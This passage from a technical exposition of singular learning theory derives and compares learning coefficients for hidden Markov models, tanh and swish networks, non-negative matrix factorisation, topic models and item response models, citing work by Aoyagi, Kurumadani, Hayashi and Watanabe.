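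Suppose the data are n independent sequences of fixed length, each starting in state 1, and all transitions between true states have positive probability. The model has H states and the true model has H0. Each output distribution has M parameters, so the model has d = H(H − 1) + MH parameters in total.

The log-sum inequality again bounds K by the divergence for labelled data, where the labels are now the whole sequence of hidden states. That divergence splits into one term for each transition and one for each output. The regular part consists of the H0(H0 − 1) free transition probabilities among the true states and the M·H0 output parameters of those states.

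The surplus part is where dependence between successive states matters. In a mixture one weight controls how often a surplus component appears. In a hidden Markov model, the process can enter a surplus state from any of the H0 true states, and all H0 of these transition probabilities have to be small. Each surplus state therefore costs H0 instead of 1:

λ ≤ [H0(H0 − 1) + M·H0]/2 + H0(H − H0).

The transitions out of a surplus state and its output parameters cost nothing, because the process never reaches it.

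Using squared error instead of the log-sum inequality halves the surplus hidden states' contribution to the bound here too, at least for outputs from a finite set, and gives λ ≤ H0(H + M − 1)/2. With M = 10, H0 = 2 and H = 3, the log-sum bound is 13 and the squared-error bound is 12, compared with d/2 = 18. Neither bound accounts for merging, which may lower λ further.

### Sums of powers in networks and mixtures

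Networks with one hidden layer and mixtures lead to the same kind of polynomial. For a network with one input and one output, the Taylor series of tanh gives

Σaᵢ tanh(bᵢx) = (Σaᵢbᵢ)x − (Σaᵢbᵢ³)x³/3 + ….

If the true function is zero, K is comparable to the sum of the squares of Σaᵢbᵢ, Σaᵢbᵢ³, Σaᵢbᵢ⁵ and so on. Finitely many of these sums are enough, since the later ones lie in the ideal generated by the earlier ones. For a one-dimensional normal mixture with known variance, the moments replace the Taylor coefficients and give the differences Σaᵢbᵢ^k − Σaⱼ*bⱼ*^k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

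A Vandermonde matrix has entries that are successive powers of a list of numbers. Aoyagi (2010), in *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory*, calls these singularities Vandermonde matrix type. The general definition allows several inputs and outputs and any evenly spaced exponents. With several inputs, each power becomes a set of monomials.

Aoyagi first splits the problem by grouping hidden units whose input weights are close together. One group is at zero, one is at each true unit, and there may be others at weights that no true unit has. The local learning coefficient is the sum of the groups' coefficients. For one input and any number of outputs, Aoyagi gives the exact λ and m for every group. For two or more inputs there are only upper bounds, which Aoyagi conjectured to be exact.

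The one-input formula allows negative weights, so it does not always apply to mixtures. When the true distribution is a single normal component with mean zero, the formula gives 3/4 for H = 2 and 1 for H = 3, which agrees with the value (H + 1)/4 calculated above for M = 1. For H = 4 it gives 7/6 instead of 5/4. The value 7/6 requires terms with positive and negative weights to cancel in the sum Σaᵢbᵢ², which is impossible in a mixture with non-negative weights.

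### Kurumadani's budget rule

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) extends the bounds to a much wider class of activation functions. The three layers are the input, hidden and output layers. Kurumadani's earlier formula, for semiregular models, applies only at nonsingular points of the set of true parameters. In three-layer networks the smallest local coefficients often occur at singular points, so the formula can give bounds far above known values.

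Suppose the network has N inputs, M outputs and H hidden units, and the true network has H0 hidden units. The new bound applies at a true parameter where all weights of the surplus hidden units are zero. The activation function must be analytic and equal zero at zero. If it is a polynomial, the general bound also requires H0 = 0. The functions in the expansion must be linearly independent over the inputs, which holds for typical continuous inputs.

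Kurumadani describes the formula as a purchase:

- The budget is N(H − H0), the number of input weights of the surplus units.
- The demand is M(H − H0), the number of their output weights. Nobody buys more items than this.
- There is a shelf for each order of derivative that is nonzero at zero, and the price of an item is that order. For tanh the prices are 1, 3, 5 and so on.
- The shelf with price k holds M items for each monomial of degree k in the N inputs.

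One selects the items in order of increasing weight and may take a fraction of the last one. Then 2λ is at most (M + N)H0 plus the number of items selected.

A volume calculation explains this bound. The region where all β surplus input weights are of size t or smaller takes up a fraction of about t^β of the volume. In that region, a sum such as Σaᵢbᵢ^k is automatically of size t^k. Making every such sum as small as t^s therefore requires restricting only those with k < s, and each restriction multiplies the volume by a further t^(s−k). K is then about t^(2s), so λ is at most the total exponent of t in the volume divided by 2s. Choosing the best s gives the same bound as before, unless there are so few surplus output weights that setting them all to zero gives a smaller one.

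Take one input, one output, tanh units and a true function of zero. The budget and the demand are both H, and each shelf holds one item. The first i items cost 1 + 3 + … + (2i − 1) = i². One can therefore buy i whole items, where i is the integer part of √H, and spend the remaining H − i² on a fraction of the next item, which costs 2i + 1. So

2λ ≤ i + (H − i²)/(2i + 1), or λ ≤ (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2).

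For H = 2 the bound is 2/3, the value Watanabe found for two tanh units. For H = 4 it is 1, compared with d/2 = 4. When H is a perfect square the bound is √H/2, so it is 5 for 100 hidden units, while d/2 is 100. Aoyagi's theorem gives the same numbers as exact values, with m = 2 when H is a perfect square and m = 1 otherwise.

The bound depends on which powers appear in the activation function's Taylor expansion at 0. These are 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on for swish, x/(1 + e^(−x)), and all the positive integers for e^x − 1. With four hidden units, the bounds are 9/8 for swish and 7/6 for e^x − 1, slightly above the value of 1 for tanh. Because tanh is odd, its expansion has no even powers, so there are fewer conditions to meet.

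If the true network has hidden units, surplus units can also copy the input weight of a true unit, as when mixture components merge. For one input and one output, the conditions at such a point involve the powers 2, 3, 4 and so on. Power 1 drops out because a small shift of the true unit's own weight absorbs that condition. With one true and one surplus tanh unit, copying gives a bound of 1 + 1/4 = 5/4, while setting the surplus unit to zero gives 3/2. Copying gives a bound at least as low for up to nine surplus units. Beyond nine, setting them to zero gives a lower bound, because the absence of even powers there matters more. For tanh networks with one input, the smaller of the two bounds equals the known exact value.

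The rule also gives useful bounds for two or more inputs. For two inputs, one output, 12 tanh units and a true function of zero, the item sizes can total at most 24. Two items of size 1, four of size 3 and two of size 5 reach that total, so λ ≤ 4, compared with d/2 = 18. Kurumadani reports that for evenly spaced sizes starting at 1, as for tanh, the rule is consistent with upper bounds that Aoyagi published in 2013.

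Aoyagi's 2010 conjecture fails for two inputs. A counterexample has one output and a group of nine hidden units at a nonzero input weight absent from the true network. The 2010 bound for this group is 9/2. In the volume calculation, moving eight of the units to within t of the ninth contributes 16 factors of t. Choosing s = 3 adds 3 factors for the sum of the output weights, 4 for the two linear conditions and 3 for the three quadratic ones. The total is 26, so λ for the group is at most 26/6 = 13/3, which is below 9/2.

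Kurumadani's bound can also be loose. Its proof covers only generic directions of the surplus input weights, in which the conditions on the output weights are independent. In other directions some of these conditions coincide, which may give a smaller candidate for λ. This happens in reduced rank regression. For square d × d matrices whose true product is zero, the bound is d²/2, but the exact λ is about 3d²/8. The bound would be exact if the conditions were independent in every direction.

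## Non-negative matrices, topic models and test-response models

Many models restrict their parameters to make them easier to interpret, for example by requiring weights to be non-negative or probabilities to sum to one. With a bounded prior, restricting a matrix product to non-negative parameters cannot lower λ, because the restriction can only remove prior volume near the truth. Whether it raises λ depends mainly on whether the true parameters lie inside the allowed region or on its edge.

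### Non-negative matrices with a true product of zero

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a data matrix by a product UV, where U is M × H, V is H × N and neither has negative entries. In a table of purchases, each of the H inner dimensions might be a type of shopper. The calculations assume n independent data matrices with the same mean UV, such as monthly records from one shop, but in practice people often factorise just one. With normal noise, K is comparable to ‖UV − W₀‖², where W₀ is the true mean. The same holds for Poisson and exponential data if the means stay positive.

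If W₀ = 0, Hayashi and Watanabe (2017), in *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, obtain λ exactly. Each entry of UV is a sum of H non-negative products, so nothing can cancel. The square of the sum lies between the sum of the squares and H times that sum. K is therefore comparable to

Σₖ |uₖ|²|vₖ|²,

where uₖ is column k of U and vₖ is row k of V. Each term uses its own parameters and contributes the smaller of M/2 and N/2, so

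λ = H·min(M, N)/2.

The multiplicity is 1 if M ≠ N and H + 1 if M = N.

For two 2 × 2 matrices, this gives λ = 2, compared with 3/2 without the non-negativity constraint. The lower value comes from pairs of rank-one matrices whose positive and negative terms cancel in the product. The difference grows with the inner dimension H. When H = 10 and the data are 2 × 2, λ is 10 for non-negative matrices but never exceeds MN/2 = 2 without the constraint.

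### Three bounds for a positive truth

The non-negative rank H0 of W₀ is the smallest inner dimension of any factorisation of W₀ into two non-negative matrices. It is at least the ordinary rank r. Hayashi and his co-authors have published three upper bounds that depend on H0. All three assume that W₀ has a factorisation U₀V₀ of inner dimension H0 with strictly positive entries.

| Bound | λ is at most | M = N = 4, H = H0 = 3 |
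|---|---|---|
| First, 2016–17 | [(H − H0)·min(M, N) + H0(M + N − 1)]/2 | 10.5 |
| Second, 2017 | [(H − H0)·min(M, N) + H0(M + N − 2) + δ]/2, with δ = 1 for odd H0 and 0 for even H0 | 9.5 |
| Third, September 2026 | [(H − H0)·min(M, N) + H0(M + N − H0)]/2 | 7.5 |

All three get the first term by treating the surplus dimensions as a separate product with true value zero. They differ in how many redundant parameters they find in the true part. The example has 24 parameters, so d/2 is 12.

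The first bound matches each true column-row pair separately. Multiplying a column by a constant and dividing its row by the same constant doesn't change their product, so each pair has one redundant parameter, which leaves 21 of the 24. The second bound groups the pairs in twos. Within a group, any 2 × 2 matrix close to the identity can go between U and V, with its inverse, without making an entry negative. A group of two therefore has four redundant parameters and the remaining pair has one, which leaves 19. The third bound groups all three pairs together, which gives nine redundant parameters and leaves 15.

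The new step in deriving the third bound is to introduce a local coordinate system. Hayashi and colleagues take the case H = H0 and a factorisation with positive entries, where U₀ has rank a and V₀ has rank b. Positive entries can increase or decrease slightly and stay positive, so the non-negativity constraint has no effect near this factorisation.

1. Choose bases in which the first-order changes in UV fill every entry except a block of size (M − a) × (N − b) in one corner.
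2. Use the errors in the other MN − (M − a)(N − b) entries as coordinates. Each contributes 1/2.
3. Set those errors to zero. The corner block is then exactly a product XY of two free matrices with inner dimension c = H0 − a − b + r.
4. Add the learning coefficient of ‖XY‖² from the reduced rank regression formula.

Unlike the argument for unconstrained matrices with a = b = r, this one covers factors whose ranks exceed the rank of their product. If H0 = r, then a = b = r and c = 0, so λ = r(M + N − r)/2 exactly. The value 7.5 in the example is therefore exact. The matrix there has non-negative rank 3, and its ordinary rank must also be 3 because a non-negative matrix of ordinary rank 1 or 2 has the same non-negative rank.

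The assumption of strict positivity matters. Let W₀ be the 2 × 2 identity matrix and H = 2. In every non-negative factorisation, U and V each have exactly one positive entry in each row and column. Near such a point, each zero entry of W₀ requires two non-negative parameters to be small, which adds 1 to λ. The two diagonal entries add 1/2 each, so λ = 3, whereas the formula in the third bound would give 2.

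### Surplus dimensions and the 2017 conjecture

Hayashi and colleagues leave the exact value for H > H0 as future work. When H0 = r, their local coordinates are enough to find it. As in mixtures, a surplus component can copy a true one instead of vanishing. Replace one true pair uvᵀ by two pairs, each with column u and row v/2. All entries remain positive, and nearby

u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ = ½[(u₁ + u₂)(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ + (u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂)ᵀ].

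The differences in the last term can have either sign, so the surplus part behaves like an unconstrained product. Repeated copying gives a point where U and V both have rank r, and the local learning coefficient there equals the unconstrained global value. The constrained global value cannot be lower than the unconstrained one, so they are equal. For M = N = 4, H = 4 and H0 = r = 3, removing the surplus pair gives an upper bound of 9.5, while copying gives the exact value, 8. The copying argument does not apply when the true matrix is zero, because there is no positive pair to copy.

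This bears on a conjecture that Hayashi and Watanabe made in their second 2017 paper on NMF:

- If H0 = r, λ equals the value for reduced rank regression.
- If H0 > r, λ is strictly greater than that value.

Hayashi and Watanabe had already tested the first bound using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method of sampling from the posterior, in *Experimental Analysis of Real Log Canonical Threshold in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2017). The second paper also included a numerical experiment, and the code is publicly available from MathWorks as *LearningCoefficient-RLCT-ofNMF*.

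The 2026 paper proves the first statement for H = H0, and the copying argument extends it to larger H when the truth has a strictly positive factorisation. The second statement is false in general. A standard example of H0 > r is the 4 × 4 matrix with rows 1100, 1010, 0101 and 0011, which has ordinary rank 3 and non-negative rank 4. Adding a small positive constant to every entry preserves both ranks and makes a strictly positive factorisation possible. For H = 4, the third bound and the reduced rank regression value are then both 8, so λ = 8 with or without the constraint.

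Hayashi and colleagues give the exact conditions for equality when H = H0 > r, in terms of the ranks a and b at the factorisation with the smallest local value:

- If M − N > H − r, the two values agree only if b = r.
- If N − M > H − r, they agree only if a = r.
- Otherwise, a − r must be at most (H − r + M − N)/2, rounded up, and b − r at most (H − r + N − M)/2, rounded up.

In the 4 × 4 example, both limits in the last condition are 1, and neither a nor b can exceed 4, so equality always holds. Whenever the conditions fail, the constrained value is at least 1/2 higher.

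### Gamma priors and variational inference

Bayesian NMF often uses gamma priors, whose density near zero is proportional to u^(φ−1), where u is a matrix entry and φ is the shape parameter. The prior concentrates near zero when φ is below 1, and its density vanishes there when φ is above 1. For small t, the prior probability that all M entries of a column are smaller than t is proportional to t^(Mφ). In *Statistical Learning Theory of Parameter-Restricted Singular Models*, Hayashi (2021) shows that the surplus term min(M, N) in the second bound becomes min(Mφ_U, Nφ_V), where φ_U and φ_V are the shapes for the two matrices. The same change applies to the third bound. The rest of the bound does not depend on the shapes, because a gamma density is positive and smooth at positive entries.

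For M = N = 4, H = 4, H0 = 3 and a common shape φ, removing the surplus pair gives an upper bound of 7.5 + 2φ on λ, and copying gives an upper bound of 8. The first bound is lower only when φ < 1/4. For every φ ≥ 1, the prior is bounded and λ is exactly 8.

For NMF, variational inference treats U and V as independent. Masahiro Kohjima calculated the coefficient of log n in its free energy, and Hayashi restates the result:

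- (H − H0)(Mφ_U + Nφ_V) + H0(M + N)/2, if Mφ_U + Nφ_V < (M + N)/2;
- H(M + N)/2 otherwise, which is d/2.

In the same example with φ = 1, the variational coefficient is 16, twice the exact λ. The divergence of the variational posterior from the true one therefore grows as 8 log n. Hayashi's published lower bound on this growth rate is 4.5 log n, because it uses the second bound on λ. Using the third bound raises it to 6.5 log n. Even without surplus dimensions, the variational coefficient remains d/2 and exceeds λ by H0²/2 when H0 = r, because redundant parameters do not reduce it as they reduce λ.

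Hayashi's numerical experiments on NMF gave both shape parameters, φ_U and φ_V, the same value (0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2). They did not test unequal shapes, where Hayashi's bound depends on only one of the two. When M = N, equal shapes give Mφ_U = Nφ_V, which is where the bound switches from one shape parameter to the other. The value 0.5 also lies on the boundary between Kohjima's two cases.

### Topic models

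Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) models each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. Suppose there are M words in the vocabulary, N documents and H topics. Column k of the M × H matrix U contains the word probabilities of topic k, and column j of the H × N matrix V contains the topic proportions of document j. Column j of UV then contains the word probabilities in document j. This factorisation is called stochastic matrix factorisation, which is NMF where the columns of U and V each sum to one.

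If all the true word probabilities are positive, K is again comparable to the squared error of the product, so LDA and stochastic matrix factorisation have the same λ. The first upper bound came from Hayashi and Watanabe (2017), in *Real Log Canonical Threshold of General Stochastic Matrix Factorization*. Hayashi's thesis then gave the exact value. The constraints can be removed in three steps:

1. The columns of UV sum to one automatically, so drop the last row of U, which leaves M − 1 rows.
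2. Take the last topic as a reference and replace each of the others by its difference from it. The word probabilities of the first document can then serve as coordinates in place of the reference topic, and they contribute (M − 1)/2.
3. The differences between the other documents and the first form a product of an (M − 1) × (H − 1) matrix and an (H − 1) × (N − 1) matrix. These matrices have no sum constraints, and the true product has rank r − 1.

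Substitution into the reduced rank regression formula gives

λ = λ(M, N, H, r) − N/2,

where λ(M, N, H, r) is the value for an unconstrained product. The subtraction reflects the N columns of UV whose sums need no learning. The inequalities that probabilities must satisfy have no further effect if the truth has r topics with strictly positive word probabilities and topic proportions, because surplus topics can again copy true ones. Here n is the number of observed words, and the set of documents stays fixed.

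For 1,000 words, 100 documents and five true topics, λ is 2,687.5 when the model has five topics and 2,925 when it has ten. Each surplus topic therefore adds 47.5 to λ, while it adds 549.5 to d/2, half the number of parameters. λ is only 10 below d/2 with five topics, where d/2 is 2,697.5, but far below it with ten, where d/2 is 5,445. Hayashi also estimated λ numerically for models with two to five topics, and the estimates were very close to the theoretical values.

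### Item response models

Item response theory models the answers of N people to M test questions. In the two-parameter model, person i has ability θᵢ, and question j has difficulty bⱼ and discrimination aⱼ, which measures how strongly the answer depends on ability. The log-odds of a correct answer are

aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ) = aⱼθᵢ − aⱼbⱼ.

The table of log-odds is thus the product of an N × 2 matrix with rows (θᵢ, 1) and a 2 × M matrix with columns (aⱼ, −aⱼbⱼ). The first matrix is constrained to have a column of ones. Only differences between abilities and difficulties matter, so *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani, 2026) sets θ₁ = 0, which leaves d = 2M + N − 1 parameters. The paper also removes the requirement in Ikejiri's earlier formula that every true discrimination be nonzero.

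One redundancy is always present. Multiplying every aⱼ by a constant and dividing all abilities and difficulties by it changes nothing. If all discriminations are nonzero and abilities differ, this is the only redundancy, and the model is otherwise regular. Further singularities arise in two ways. A question with aⱼ = 0 has an arbitrary difficulty, and if everyone has the same ability, each question can be rescaled separately. When a question has zero discrimination and its difficulty also equals the common ability, K contains the term

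aⱼ² Σᵢ(θᵢ − bⱼ)²,

which has no quadratic part and so does not appear in the Fisher information matrix. Suzuki and colleagues show that the local learning coefficient is half the rank of that matrix plus 1/2 for each such question.

The global value depends only on the true probabilities of correct answers. Let L be the number of questions for which this probability differs between people, and R the number for which the first person's probability is not 1/2.

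| True probabilities | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| N ≥ 2; at least one question varies between people | (M + N − 2 + L)/2 | 1 |
| N ≥ 2; no question varies, but some probabilities are not 1/2 | (M + N − 1)/2 | M − R + 1 |
| N ≥ 2; every probability is 1/2 | M/2 | 1 |
| N = 1 | M/2 | M − R + 1 |

For 20 questions and 100 people, d/2 is 69.5. If all the questions distinguish between people, λ is 69. If only ten do, λ is 64, because each of the other ten adds 1/2 instead of 1. Those ten have zero discrimination, so their answers must have probability 1/2 for everyone. If every answer has probability 1/2, setting all 20 discriminations to zero is enough to match the true distribution, and λ is 10.

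In these formulas, each complete table of answers is one observation, and the number of tables grows while the people, their abilities and the questions stay the same. Most tests gain data by adding people, which also adds ability parameters, so the formulas do not apply to them. Suzuki and colleagues also leave open the three-parameter model, which adds a parameter for the probability of guessing each question correctly.
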